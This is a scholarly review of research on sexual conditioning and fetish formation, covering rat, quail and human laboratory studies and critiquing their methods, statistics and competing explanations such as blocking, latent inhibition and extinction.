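The males in the first row, which had no earlier experience, were supposed to show normal learning, but their split of ten to six could easily arise by chance (p = 0.32). They averaged 1.6 ejaculations with the scented female and 1.1 with the other, a difference that is also not statistically significant. Because this comparison group barely had a preference, it is hard to show that something abolished the preference in other males. The comparison figures are identical in both experiments, so the two seem to share one set of males, and an unlucky sample would affect both.

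Another comparison group trained only with unscented females, and 12 of its 16 males first ejaculated with the unscented female. The two comparison groups differed reliably, so the training had some effect. But males in the second group had never met an almond-scented female, and some may have avoided her because the smell was unfamiliar.

The weak preference may have to do with the shorter sessions. Each ended soon after one ejaculation, whereas earlier experiments allowed half an hour and several ejaculations. The shorter sessions gave every male the same number of rewards but probably made the experiment less sensitive.

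#### Blocking, or something else?

The first experiment looked for a known effect called the US pre-exposure effect, in which an animal that has already met the unconditioned stimulus (US) on its own is slower to learn about a cue that later accompanies it. In a 1956 experiment by Taylor, people who had felt puffs of air on the eye beforehand later blinked less at a light that signalled the puff. Conditioning was weaker when the earlier puffs had been stronger.

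Quintana and colleagues put the rat result under the heading "US pre-exposure (blocking)", which treats the two terms as equivalent. US pre-exposure is a procedure and its effect, while blocking is one possible explanation of that effect. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. If a tone then begins to sound whenever the light comes on, the animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food. Similarly, for a male rat with earlier sexual experience, the chamber or the natural smell of a receptive female might already predict sex, so he would learn little about the almond scent.

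The other standard explanation is habituation, in which repeated experience makes the reward itself less potent, so new cues become less strongly associated with it. Training in a new chamber should restore learning about the scent if the old chamber was blocking it, but should make little difference if ejaculation has become less rewarding.

Habituation fits the rat results poorly. Males usually learn their preference over many sessions, so ejaculation evidently stays rewarding after many repetitions, and one more at the start should not change that. Quintana Zunino also ran the experiment in reverse. Males that ejaculated once with a scented female and then had ten sessions with unscented ones did prefer the unscented female. Eleven of 16 ejaculated with her first, which could be chance, but the males also averaged 1.9 ejaculations with her and 1.0 with the scented female, a significant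 difference. If one earlier ejaculation had made later ones less rewarding, this group should have had trouble learning too.

The chamber is also a weak candidate for blocking. Before any of the males met a female, they had all spent five half-hour periods in it with nothing happening, which should have made it a poor predictor of sex. The remaining candidate is the natural smell of a female in heat, which triggers dopamine release in a male's brain without any training, whereas a neutral smell does so only after repeated pairing with sexual reward. Quintana Zunino suggests that rats are biologically prepared to connect the smell of a female in heat with sex, so a single ejaculation may be enough to establish the connection.

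Quintana Zunino, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *I still remember her perfume*, offered a related explanation, overshadowing, in which a strong cue reduces learning about a weaker one present at the same time, even if the animal has learned about neither before. They point out that the natural smell matters most to males during their first sexual experiences and less afterwards. But overshadowing alone would also affect inexperienced males, who smell both odours from the first session, so it doesn't explain why an earlier ejaculation with an unscented female should matter.

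The results could also be explained without any interference in learning about almond. By the time of the test, males with five earlier ejaculations had found both unscented and scented females rewarding, so they may have learned to like almond and still had no reason to choose between the two. The reversed experiment fits this explanation too, because males that ejaculated five times with scented females before ten sessions with unscented ones also had no clear preference. The explanation is less convincing for males that had only one ejaculation with an unscented female and ten with scented ones.

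Measuring the response to almond by itself could help here. Quintana Zunino exposed males to the odour and counted recently active brain cells in five males from each group. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pursuing rewards, males with earlier unscented partners averaged just under 50 active cells, compared with 162 in males trained with the scent from the start. This difference suggests weaker learning about almond in the first group, but the count is a doubtful measure of learning because males trained only with unscented females averaged 101, and they had no reason to have learned about almond.

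Earlier sexual experience can hinder a new preference or help it form. Quintana and colleagues also report that clitoral stimulation does not create a place preference in females that have already had paced copulation. But in another experiment, females that had mated on four earlier occasions learned to prefer an object after one more mating, while inexperienced females did not. Experience may make sex more rewarding for a female while also giving her other cues that already predict it. Which effect is stronger could depend on how similar the new situation is to the old one.

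#### Latent inhibition

The gauze pad experiment concerns a different kind of history, in which an animal has often met a cue without any consequence. Such an animal is slow to learn about the cue when the cue later begins to signal something. This effect, called latent inhibition, occurs in many kinds of conditioning. Most theories hold that the animal stops paying attention to the cue, though researchers still dispute whether it fails to form the new association or forms it and has trouble retrieving it.

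In blocking, the animal already has a good predictor of the reward, whereas in latent inhibition it has learned that the cue is not worth attending to. Latent inhibition also differs from learning that a cue is bad. Kippin's males that encountered almond scent only on unreceptive females later chose against it, whereas Quintana Zunino's males that encountered it five times on gauze were indifferent to it.

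Those five exposures may not have caused the indifference. Eleven of 16 males chose the scented female first after one exposure to almond, compared with about half after five, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Quintana and colleagues later wrote that the group with one exposure had a significant preference, but the thesis reports p = 0.13 for first choice and no reliable difference in the number of ejaculations. The result is in the direction that latent inhibition predicts, and that explanation is plausible because latent inhibition is so common elsewhere, but the rat data alone would not convince a skeptic.

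If latent inhibition applies to sexual learning, it limits which incidental features an animal is likely to come to prefer. A rat would be much less likely to form a preference for a smell it had lived with for months, even if every partner carried it, than for a feature it first encountered together with sexual reward.

### How firm is the evidence for each condition?

- **The brain's opioids must be able to act.** This is the firmest finding. It holds for both sexes, and for places as well as partners, and it has support from voles in another laboratory. Why naloxone reverses the preference is still unclear.
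- **In males, the cue must be present after ejaculation.** The evidence is good, because one experiment removed the scented female at that point and another introduced her only then. Both come from Pfaus's laboratory.
- **The cue and reward must usually occur together in several sessions.** One was too few and five were enough in the one direct comparison. Oxytocin may reduce the number.
- **Arousal must build up first.** This is plausible for males, but the partition experiment changed too many things at once to be sure.
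- **The situation must not be frustrating.** The evidence is one experiment in females with a clear reversal, and frustration is an inference from their behaviour.
- **Neither the sexual reward nor the scent should be too familiar.** Both ideas have strong support from other kinds of conditioning, but only weak support from these experiments on partner preference.
- **Dopamine may or may not be necessary.** The answer varies with the drug, the sex of the animal and the kind of cue.

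## When does an object become a sexual target in its own right?

A rat that has learned to prefer an almond scent or a jacket still mates with another rat, but male Japanese quail can learn to copulate with an object instead of another quail. This makes them the closest animal model of a fetish. Most of the quail research comes from Michael Domjan's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin and from collaborators at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul.

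A male quail mates by grabbing the back of the female's head or neck, climbing onto her back, and arching until his cloaca (the opening through which birds pass sperm) touches hers. Experimenters can count the same movements when he makes them on an object.

In 1988, Domjan and others showed males a bright yellow stuffed toy dog for 30 seconds before each meeting with a female. The males soon learned to approach the toy, but they never tried to mate with it. After similar training, males mounted a live female with orange feathers attached to her but did not respond to the feathers alone. These results suggested that pairing an object with a female could make it attractive without making males try to mate with it.

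### Covering a stuffed head with cloth

Domjan, Huber-McDonald and Holloway (1992), in *Conditioning copulatory behavior to an artificial object*, started instead with an object that sexually experienced males will mount: the stuffed head and neck of a female, fixed in front of a terrycloth cushion. On each trial, a male had 30 seconds with the object before a live female joined him for five minutes. Once he was copulating with the object, the experimenters gradually covered the neck, and later the head, with terrycloth, going back a step if he stopped. Other males had an object made entirely of terrycloth from the first trial. After 15 to 20 trials, each male spent five minutes with the all-cloth object and no female.

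Two more experiments varied the training. In one, some males met the female a day after seeing the object rather than immediately. In the other, the head stayed uncovered until the test.

| Training | Males that made cloacal contact with the all-cloth object |
|---|---|
| Head gradually covered, female straight afterwards | 8 of 17, and 4 of 10 in a repeat |
| Head gradually covered, female a day later | 4 of 10 |
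| All cloth from the start, female straight afterwards | 3 of 17 |
| Head never covered, female straight afterwards | 1 of 13 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 8 and 3 out of 17. But across all three experiments, 43% of the males that had gradual covering copulated with the cloth, compared with 13% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

The result for the males that met the female a day later is surprising because the object did not signal that a female was coming. Domjan and colleagues suggest that these males learned from live females to associate the sight of a female's head with copulation, and separately learned from the object to associate the cloth with the head it partly covered. In their account, the head then linked the cloth to copulation. This would also explain why training mostly failed with the all-cloth object and the uncovered head, since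 neither showed the males cloth and a head together.

Another possible explanation is that the change was gradual. Each object in the sequence looked much like the last one the male had mounted, while males trained with an uncovered head faced a sudden change in the test. Presenting the partly covered objects in random order would help separate these explanations, because the cloth and the head would still appear together but the change would no longer be gradual.

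Gradual covering made males more likely to copulate with the cloth object but not more likely to approach it. Quintana writes that these males also spent more time around the object in the test, but the original measurements show no difference. The other males may have stayed nearby because females had always appeared in that part of the chamber.

### When the females stop coming

If a male pursues an object only because it predicts a female, he should lose interest once females stop appearing. Köksal, Domjan and colleagues (2004), in *An animal model of fetishism*, tested this by pairing a terrycloth object with access to a female and then presenting the object alone. About half the males had started copulating with the object, and they kept responding to it, while males that had only learned to approach it lost interest.

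The experimenters also tried a light in place of the object, and food in place of the female. Neither produced copulation with the cue or lasting interest in it. In a further experiment, males that persisted with the terrycloth did not persist with a light, which makes it less likely that they were slow to give up on cues in general.

Köksal, Kumru and Domjan (2017), in *Resistance to Extinction and Psychopathology*, asked whether the object could also act as a reward. Each of 39 males had 30 trials in which an all-cloth object appeared shortly before a female. In the next 30 trials, a flashing light came on before the object and no female appeared. Twenty of the males copulated with the object at some point.

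| During the 30 trials without a female | First trial | Last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the object, males that copulated with it | 23 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Time near the object, other males | 9.3 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Cloacal contacts, males that copulated with it | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The males that copulated with the object also began to approach the light, although the light had never preceded a female. They approached it about as much as 17 other males did for which the light had signalled a real female. For these birds, the object could act as an unconditioned stimulus (US), making a new cue attractive without a female.

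Pairing was necessary in this experiment, since twelve males that met the object and the female at least 35 minutes apart never learned to approach the object. The all-cloth object had never appeared with a female's head, so only the female's arrival could link it to copulation. That would explain the apparent conflict with the earlier result, in which meeting the female a day later made no difference.

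The experimenters explain the persistence by proposing that copulating with the object is itself rewarding. On this account, these males still rewarded themselves on every trial, so the conditions for extinction were never met. A light can't provide this reward because a male can't mount it.

The experimenters did not assign males to copulate with the object, and males with a stronger sex drive may be more likely both to start copulating with it and to continue. In the 2017 experiment, seven of the 20 males first copulated with the object after the females no longer appeared. Including them makes the group look more persistent than it would if the experimenters had sorted the males beforehand. It also accounts for some of the rise in cloacal contacts, since they started from zero.

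Lack of access to females may explain more of that rise. Köksal, Kumru and colleagues (2021) trained 57 males, then gave some a female in the home cage while the object appeared alone in the test chamber. Among males that copulated with the object, copulation increased only in those without a female at home. Those with a female continued to copulate with the object, so deprivation may explain the increase but not why the behaviour persists.

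### How much the object resembles a female

An object that looks partly like a female is more likely to become a sexual target than an arbitrary one, even when the male already has a good predictor of sex. *The Role of Pavlovian Conditioning in Sexual Behavior* (Akins, 2004) describes three blocking experiments from Domjan's laboratory. Males first learned that a buzzer and a flashing green light signalled a female. The experimenters then added an object to the signal and later tested whether males would approach the object alone.

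Males learned little about the object when it was a wood block or a terrycloth object they could have mounted, which is the normal blocking effect. But when the terrycloth object had a stuffed female head on top, they approached it as much as control males did. These results are clearer evidence of blocking in sexual learning than the rat experiments provide, and they also show a limit to blocking.

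One explanation is that the head attracts more attention, but training is still necessary. Cusato and Domjan (2012) note in *Naturalistic Conditioned Stimuli Facilitate Sexual Conditioning* that males hardly ever copulated with a headed object in an earlier experiment that presented it separately from the female.

Headed objects also seem to resist both latent inhibition and extinction. In *Extinction of conditioned sexual responses in male Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica)* (Krause, Cusato and Domjan, 2003), males had only five pairings of an object with a female, followed by 90 presentations of the object alone. Males trained with a plain object stopped responding, while those trained with a headed object were still responding sexually at the end, at about the same rate as before. This might be a direct effect of the object's resemblance to a female. But a head also makes males more likely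 to copulate with an object, and copulation may keep the response going.

Quail may have evolved to learn quickly about the sight of a female's head, which is often the first part of her that a male sees in tall grass. Alternatively, animals may learn more easily about any cue that resembles the reward. Cusato and Domjan tested the second idea with colours that no male would have met in nature. They coloured the heads and necks of live females red or blue, and paired them with either a red object with a stuffed head or a blue object without one. The object and the female matched in colour for some males but not for others.

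After seven trials, males whose object matched the female in colour had made more grabs and cloacal contacts. The head increased mounts and cloacal contacts. Neither the colour match nor the head affected how long males spent near the object. Quail are unlikely to have evolved to favour a match between red cloth and a red-headed female, so the colour effect suggests that similarity itself helps an object become a sexual target.

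The experiment had only five to seven males in each group, and every headed object was red while every headless one was blue, so it is better evidence about matching colours than about heads. Similarity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Cusato and Domjan report that a female's head helps males learn about an object even when the reward is food, which does not resemble a female.

Objects become sexual targets more easily when they resemble a partner, so a fetish for an object that starts with no such resemblance is harder to explain. The gradual covering experiments suggest one way it could form. Cloth that first appears together with a female's features can continue to attract copulation after those features are gone.

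### One minute or twenty

The time between the object's appearance and the female's arrival affects whether a male directs his behaviour at the object. In *Topography of sexually conditioned behavior in male Japanese quail*, Akins, Domjan and Gutiérrez (1994) presented a wood block for different lengths of time before a female arrived. When she came after one minute, males learned to stay and move around near the block. When she came after 20 minutes, they approached the block somewhat, but became more active in areas further from it.

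The block changed how males in both conditions behaved, so both groups had learned something. Akins explains the difference between them by treating sexual behaviour as a sequence that starts with a general search, narrows to a particular place and ends in copulation. A cue triggers the general search if it appears long before the female does, but attracts the male to the cue itself if it appears just before her. On this account, an object is more likely to become a target if it appears close to the time of mating.

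An object's resemblance to a female might make up for a long delay, but accounts of the experiment conflict. Cusato and Domjan write that Akins found strong approach even with a 20-minute interval, and they suggest that the resemblance contributed. In *Situating Human Sexual Conditioning*, Hoffmann (2017) writes that Akins found no learned approach at 20 minutes in the same experiment, which used a model of a bird.

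### Choosing the object over the female

Sign tracking, which the rats showed with the lever, is very common in male quail. Burns and Domjan (1996), in *Sign Tracking Versus Goal Tracking*, placed the cue up to 91 centimetres from the door where the female would enter, and males mostly went to the cue rather than the door. In studies with food, a greater distance or a pause between cue and reward has made animals more likely to go to where the food arrives, but neither change made the quail more likely to go to the door.

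Burns and Domjan suggest that this could be a special feature of sexual learning, but they also point to differences in procedure. Before the cue is introduced, animals in food experiments often learn where the food arrives, and the quail had no such training. Food also stays in place, whereas a female can walk over to the male, so he may lose little by waiting in the wrong place.

If a male stays with the object after the female arrives, it is harder to explain his behavior as waiting for her. Hoffmann reports that some males remained near a wood block or terrycloth object, and sometimes interacted with it sexually, while a female was present. Köksal, Kumru and Domjan also mention males copulating with the terrycloth while a live female was available. Neither account includes the number of males that did this. The figure of about half refers to males that copulated with the object at all,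 not to males that chose it over a female. That figure varies, and was 21 of 57 in the 2021 experiment.

Hoffmann calls sign tracking maladaptive. If a male misses a chance to mate because he is occupied with a piece of cloth, his learning has clearly failed to serve reproduction. But if copulating with the cloth is rewarding, he may be choosing one reward over another, so it is less clear that his learning has failed to bring him reward.

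Copulating with an object also may not reduce a male's reproductive success. In *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System*, Cetinkaya and Domjan (2006) trained male quail with a terrycloth object, and about half came to copulate with it. Each male then met a female, with the object present for 30 seconds beforehand and throughout the meeting. The males that had copulated with the object took longer to make cloacal contact with the female and mated less efficiently. Yet they fertilized a greater proportion of the females' eggs than the other males did, which the experimenters had not expected from earlier research.

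One possible reason is that the object prepared these males for mating. Akins describes an experiment in which males released more semen and more sperm after a cue that had previously signalled a female. If the object especially aroused the males that copulated with it, it may have had a stronger effect on them. They may also have been more fertile to begin with, since they were again a self-selected group.

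The fertilization result is good evidence that a male can copulate with an object and still reproduce successfully. It is weaker evidence about what would happen outside the laboratory, where the female could leave or mate with a rival if the male is slow. It also doesn't show that copulating with cloth is useful in itself.

Learning sexual cues seems to be useful in at least one fish species. Akins reports that male blue gouramis produced more young when a learned signal preceded the female's arrival than when she arrived without warning. Natural selection could therefore favour this kind of learning even if it sometimes leads a male to court an object, which can never produce offspring.

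## Can a fetish be conditioned in people in the laboratory?

People can learn to respond sexually to pictures and scents that accompany sexual stimulation, but in the laboratory these responses are usually small, and nobody has shown that they develop into a fetish. That would require evidence that people later sought out the cue or came to need it, as some male rats came to need their jackets. Most human experiments last one session and measure arousal within minutes of the training. Researchers measure arousal in men with a gauge that fits around the penis and records changes in its circumference, and in women with a tampon-sized probe that shines a light on the vaginal wall to detect changes in blood flow.

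### The boot experiments

In *Sexual Fetishism*, Rachman (1966) showed three men a colour slide of a pair of women's boots, immediately followed by slides of nude women. Rachman counted a man as conditioned once he had responded sexually to the boots five times in a row, which took the three men 30, 65 and 24 trials. The response then faded when the boots appeared without the nudes, but later returned without further training.

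Men who spend a session looking at nudes may become aroused enough to respond to almost anything on the screen. Rachman's experiment could not rule out this effect, which psychologists call pseudo-conditioning. Brom (2016), in *The role of incentive learning and cognitive regulation in sexual arousal*, adds that Rachman did not decide in advance how large a response had to be to count.

Rachman and Hodgson (1968), in *Experimentally-Induced "Sexual Fetishism"*, repeated the experiment with five participants and added a condition in which the nudes came before the boots. All five learned to respond to the boots when the boots came first, but none reached the criterion when the order was reversed. If the response had only been arousal left over from the nudes, showing the boots just after them should have produced it at least as well.

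But there was no separate control group, so experience in one condition could have affected the other. Reversing the order is also not a neutral comparison, because boots that always follow the nudes signal that the nudes are over, which might suppress a response. A random order, like the one Kippin used with rats, would have been a better baseline.

Expectation is harder to rule out. A man who has worked out that nudes follow boots may imagine a nude woman as soon as he sees the boots, and respond to her instead of the boots. He could do this on purpose, because men have some voluntary control over erections. Brom describes two experiments by Rosen and colleagues. In one, men listening to erotic recordings learned to hold back their erections when a red light came on. In the other, men who received visual feedback and money learned to increase their erections without any erotic material.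 Rosen's team did not check whether these men were fantasising. A participant who guessed what Rachman hoped to find could have done something similar.

In 1978, Kantorowitz used a stronger reward. Eight men each masturbated in eight sessions while looking at slides of nude women. Each man saw one slide during the high arousal before orgasm, another during the refractory period just after it, and a third as he later returned to rest. Afterwards, the slide shown before orgasm increased the men's erections, and the slide shown during the refractory period reduced them.

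This looks like the opposite of the result in male rats, which learned to prefer a scent only if it was present after ejaculation. But Kantorowitz measured erections, while the rat experiments measured choice of partner. A slide that a man always sees as his erection subsides might come to reduce erections without becoming less attractive to him. The slides also showed nude women, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an arbitrary object becomes arousing.

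O'Donohue and Plaud (1994) reviewed this early work in *The conditioning of human sexual arousal* and blamed methodological problems for the lack of firm conclusions. According to Brom, they judged the evidence for a link between classical conditioning and human sexual behaviour to be thin. That was reasonable at the time, because the best evidence for a fetish-like response came from only eight people who were shown boots.

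### Better controls, mixed results

Most later experiments use two cues. For example, sexual stimulation follows one picture but never the other. If people respond more to the paired picture, general arousal is an unlikely explanation, because it should increase the response to both. Some experiments also include a separate group that receives the cue and the reward at different times.

*Classical-Conditioning of Female Sexual Arousal* (Letourneau and O'Donohue, 1997) found no conditioning. Women in the experimental group saw an amber light together with excerpts from erotic videos, while a separate control group saw the same light and videos at different times. Letourneau and O'Donohue suspected that the videos were not arousing enough. Brom doubts this because later experiments produced learning with a reward that had only a weak genital effect. Brom suggests that a coloured light may have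 had too little to do with sex.

Lalumière and Quinsey (1998) had more success with a cue that was already sexual. Ten men saw a slide of a nude woman followed by an erotic film, and ten others saw only the slide. The first group's response to the slide rose relative to their responses to other slides, and the second group's fell. Part of the difference between the groups therefore came from the second group losing interest in a picture they had seen 11 times. The experiment shows that a film can strengthen or preserve an existing attraction, but not that it can create a new one.

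Plaud and Martini (1999) used a picture of a jar of pennies, which has no obvious sexual meaning. In one arrangement, each man saw the jar for 15 seconds and then explicit slides he had chosen beforehand for 30 seconds. The men's erections increased with this arrangement, but not when the slides came first or the order was random. The study had better controls than Rachman's, but it tested each arrangement on only three men, according to the original abstract as reproduced on the website Behaviorist Book Club.

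Hoffmann, Janssen and Turner (2004) compared a sexual cue with a nonsexual one. Before an erotic film, participants saw a picture of either the abdomen of someone of the opposite sex or a gun. When the picture appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, both sexes showed stronger conditioning to the abdomen. When it was clearly visible, men still showed stronger conditioning to the abdomen, but women showed stronger conditioning to the gun. Because women's skin conductance rose more for the gun than for the abdomen, Hoffmann suggests that the gun made them anxious and that the anxiety added to their sexual arousal. Brom points out that the results in men only approached statistical significance.

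Stephanie Both's group in the Netherlands used brief vibration of the clitoris instead of films. In one experiment, the cues were two cartoon drawings of men's faces, and women's genital response became stronger to the face that came before the vibration. In another, the cues were erotic pictures shown too briefly for the women to identify in a recognition test, but the women still responded more to the picture paired with vibration. Expectation is a less likely explanation here than in the boot experiments, since a woman can hardly decide to imagine a vibration when she has not consciously seen the cue. But because the pictures were erotic, the experiment does not show that the same thing happens with an arbitrary object.

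The closest human equivalent of the almond experiment took place in couples' homes. In 2012, Hoffmann, Peterson and Garner gave seven couples two scents, basil and geranium. Over two weeks, the woman used one scent on three occasions when the couple had sex and the other on three occasions when they did something else together, such as watching a film. Seven control couples used both scents only when they were not having sex. Back in the laboratory, men in the experimental group had a stronger genital response to the scent that had accompanied sex, relative to the control group. Some of them were tested as long as 11 days after the last pairing, much later than in most human experiments.

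The next table summarises the main studies, using details from Hoffmann's list. The number of trials is how many times the paired cue appeared in training, including a few times without the reward in the 1997 and 1999 experiments.

| Study | Participants | Cue | Reward | Trials | Learned genital response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letourneau and O'Donohue, 1997 | 25 women | Amber light | Erotic film | 50 | None |
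| Lalumière and Quinsey, 1998 | 20 men | Nude woman | Erotic film | 11 | Yes |
| Plaud and Martini, 1999 | 9 men | Jar of pennies | Erotic slides | 45 | Yes |
| Hoffmann and others, 2004 | 27 women, 29 men | Abdomen or gun | Erotic film | 11 | Depended on sex and cue |
| Both and others, 2008 | 17 women | Cartoon face | Vibration | 10 | Yes |
| Both and others, 2008 | 18 women | Unseen erotic picture | Vibration | 24 | Yes |
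| Both and others, 2011 | 32 women | Neutral picture | Vibration | 8 | Yes |
| Hoffmann and others, 2012 | 14 men | Scent | Sex with partner | 3 | Yes |
| Brom and colleagues, 2014 | 62 women, 40 men | Cartoon face | Vibration | 10 | In women only |

### Cartoon faces under coloured light

The 2014 experiment in the last row is one of the largest, and it tested both sexes with the same procedure. Brom and colleagues first showed each participant two cartoon faces, four times each, without vibration. In training, each face appeared ten more times, for nine seconds each time. Two seconds of genital vibration began near the end of every appearance of one face, while the other face always appeared without it. Both faces then appeared ten times without vibration, to extinguish the response, and three more times as a final test.

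The study used coloured lighting to test whether an extinguished response returns when the setting changes. Some participants were trained under pink light and others under yellow. For about half of the participants, the colour changed for the extinction phase and changed back for the final test. For the rest, it stayed the same throughout.

After each picture in the untrained, extinction and test phases, participants rated how it made them feel, how sexually arousing it was and how much they had expected a vibration. The table shows what they learned about the paired face and what happened in the group whose lighting changed back.

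| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the vibration | Learned, faded, then returned | Learned, faded, then returned |
| Rating the face as arousing | Learned, faded, then returned | Learned less strongly, with no clear fading or return |
| Feeling positive about the face | Learned, faded, then returned | Not learned |
| Genital response | Learned, did not fully fade, no clear return | Not learned |

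The men knew which face signalled the vibration, but they did not come to like it more and showed no genital response to it. Learning that a cue signals a reward is evidently not enough to make the cue attractive. The women showed learning on all four measures, and those with a stronger genital response to the face also tended to expect the vibration more and rate the face as more arousing.

Measurement problems could partly explain the result in men. During training, the gauge recorded a smaller circumference with the paired face than with the other one, even while the vibrator was running. Brom and colleagues note that the penis can lengthen and narrow at the start of an erection, so the gauge may have registered early arousal as a decrease. Vibration without an erotic film may also arouse men only weakly. The experiment included fewer men than women (40 versus 62), so it was less likely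 to detect a small effect in men. None of this explains why the men did not come to feel more positive about the face.

The clearest evidence of renewal is that both sexes expected a vibration again when the lighting changed back to the original colour, but not when it had stayed the same. Some of this expectation may have come from the light itself, since participants had felt the vibration only under that colour. Men whose lighting changed back also expected a vibration more after the face that had never signalled one. Brom and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants had learned that this face meant no vibration and the change of light disrupted this learning.

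The experimenters also tried to measure attraction without asking about it. Participants pulled a joystick towards themselves or pushed it away in response to pictures, and pulling faster than pushing counted as a tendency to approach. Participants whose lighting had changed during extinction were quicker to approach all kinds of pictures, including neutral objects. They showed no special tendency to approach the face that had been paired with vibration, so the task provides little evidence that the face had become a sexual target.

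A 2015 experiment from the same group found stronger evidence of renewal. It used sexual pictures as cues with 62 women and tested them again on a second day. Hoffmann reports that the women's genital responses and ratings both returned, but that D-cycloserine, a drug that affects a brain receptor involved in learning, prevented this. The response to a sexual cue can therefore outlast extinction in people too, although the evidence that genital responses return comes only from women and from pictures that were already sexual.

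### Later studies, and some failures

Rat experiments have given conflicting results on whether learning a sexual preference requires dopamine. In *The effect of a dopamine antagonist on conditioning of sexual arousal*, Brom, Laan and colleagues (2016) gave 58 women either haloperidol, a dopamine blocker, or a placebo three hours before training with cartoon faces and vibration. Haloperidol changed the genital response to the vibration but had no significant effect on the learned response to the face. The learned response was weak, so there was little for a drug to reduce. The result does not show that dopamine is involved in human sexual conditioning, although Hoffmann cites it as evidence of this.

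*A randomized, placebo-controlled laboratory study of the effects of D-cycloserine* (Both, Van Veen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the drug that had strengthened extinction could also strengthen the original learning. Fifty women saw two pictures of a man's abdomen that differed only in the colour of his underwear, and vibration usually followed one of them. A day later, women who had taken the drug felt more positive about both pictures, including the one that had never been followed by vibration. The experimenters called the results largely inconclusive and the sample too small.

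Experiments that paired sexual pictures with pain have also given inconsistent results. In 2008, Both's group paired an erotic picture with a painful stimulus to the wrist and found that women's genital response to the picture fell. *Extinction of Aversive Classically Conditioned Human Sexual Response* (Brom, Laan and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar procedure with 34 women and 38 men, in which only the women showed a reduced genital response. A 2017 experiment with 71 women, about half of whom had pain during intercourse, found no learned genital response, although the women's ratings changed.

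Brain imaging gives more consistent results. Klucken and others (2009) paired a simple shape with erotic pictures, and the shape came to activate brain areas involved in reward, mainly in people who had noticed the pairing. Some of the learned activity was stronger in men, the reverse of the sex difference in the cartoon face experiment. Krikova, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Appetitive conditioning with pornographic stimuli elicits stronger activation in reward regions*, found that men's nucleus accumbens was more active when they anticipated pornography than when they anticipated money. These studies are good evidence that people learn which cues signal erotic pictures. But a person can look forward to pornography without being aroused by the shape that signals it, just as the men in the cartoon face experiment expected a vibration without coming to like the face.

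There is no known preregistered replication of a learned genital response to a neutral cue. Researchers who preregister commit in advance to particular measures and analyses. Preregistration would be especially useful here because researchers often measure several kinds of response over several time intervals and find an effect on only some of them.

### Why are the effects weaker than in animals?

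Hoffmann exaggerates the difference between animals and people in sexual conditioning experiments by writing that almost all animals learn, and learn quickly, while people learn less reliably. Not all the male rats came to prefer jacketed females, and many of the male quail never copulated with the cloth object. Still, the animals that learned changed how they mated, while most of the human evidence consists of small changes in blood flow or ratings.

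#### Long sexual histories

Most of the rats had never mated before training, but the people in these experiments were adults, usually with years of sexual experience. Earlier experience may block learning about a new cue, although the evidence for this in rats is weak. Quintana and colleagues also consider an animal's first experiences of sexual reward especially important. Testing people at that stage would raise obvious problems, and *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* (2024) notes that researchers have mostly studied sexual conditioning in animals for ethical reasons.

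There is conflicting indirect evidence on whether long sexual experience weakens conditioning. Women in the cartoon face experiment had more experience with vibrators than the men, yet they learned more. *Are frequent porn users more sensitive to sexual cues?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who often watched pornography showed weaker bodily responses to signals that sexual content was coming. That is consistent with weaker conditioning, but Hoffmann lists three studies in which men with compulsive sexual behaviour learned more strongly than other men. People differ in many ways besides experience, so these comparisons can't settle the question. Among marmosets, sexually experienced animals learned about as well as inexperienced ones.

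From the 1960s, therapists tried to make homosexual men heterosexual by pairing pictures of men with electric shocks. Some reported success, but Brom points out that most of this work lacked proper controls and that self-reports of change may be unreliable. Hoffmann describes such therapies as mostly unsuccessful. These failures fit the idea that adult preferences are hard to change through conditioning, but replacing an existing orientation is a much larger change than adding an interest in a new cue.

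#### Mild rewards and few trials

Two seconds of vibration is a modest reward compared with half an hour of mating. Participants in the cartoon face experiment rated the vibration 3.3 out of 5 for pleasantness and reported only slight arousal, with averages of 2.2 for men and 2.6 for women on another five-point scale.

The experiment with couples used a much stronger reward than laboratory experiments, but Brom notes that the men's learned responses were no larger. This counts against mild rewards being the only reason the laboratory responses are small. But the men had only three pairings and were tested after a delay, while most laboratory participants had at least eight pairings and were tested immediately. The stronger reward might have made up for these differences. According to Hoffmann, nobody has directly compared different sexual rewards in people.

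The number of trials is probably not the main problem. The experiment with the amber light had one of the longest training periods and produced no effect, while others produced one after eight or ten trials. Rats also need only a few sessions, but each lasts much longer than a human trial, and the sessions are days apart. Most human participants have all their trials in one sitting. None of these human experiments varied only the number or spacing of trials.

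#### Neutral cues

Quail learn more readily to copulate with an object that resembles a female, so a cartoon face may be a poor cue. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the others, but the results are mixed. A picture of an abdomen worked better as a cue than a picture of a gun, except in women who could see the abdomen clearly. Brom suggests that a man's abdomen may not be especially sexual for women unless the picture includes his genitals.

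A sexual cue may help, but it does not make the effect reliable. Brom and colleagues report that men developed a genital response when they replaced the cartoon faces with sexual pictures and kept the same vibration, which seems to support the explanation well. Hoffmann lists two later experiments from the group that used sexual pictures, each with 53 women and 40 men. One found a learned genital response only in men, and the other only in women.

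#### A difference in measurement, or between species

Animal experiments usually measure which partner or place an animal approaches, while human experiments usually measure arousal. Approach may be easier to change than arousal. The joystick task did not support this idea, but pulling a joystick is very different from choosing a partner. Hoffmann mentions one study, from 1990, that found evidence of sign tracking in human sexual behaviour. *Female Genital Arousal* (2020), a commentary, argues that weak laboratory effects do not rule out a role for learning and calls for systematic work on which cues and procedures produce learning.

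People may also learn differently from rats because they can reason about the experiment and control their responses. In one experiment Hoffmann lists, men's learned ratings faded faster when they were told to calm their emotions. In women, the same instruction instead affected their tendency to approach the picture. Conscious control can therefore change how a learned response is expressed, but it may not explain the whole difference from rats.

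People also show weaker and less reliable conditioning than animals in laboratory studies of fear and drug cues, so the weakness seems less likely to be specific to human sexual learning. Hoffmann points out that many researchers nevertheless think conditioning is important in phobias and addiction. The laboratory may be a poor place to produce strong learning in people, or people may generally depend less on this kind of learning. Existing experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because no one has trained people and animals with similar rewards and cues and then measured the same behaviour. Repeating the scent experiment with more couples and more pairings, and then letting people choose between the scents, would come closer to such a comparison.

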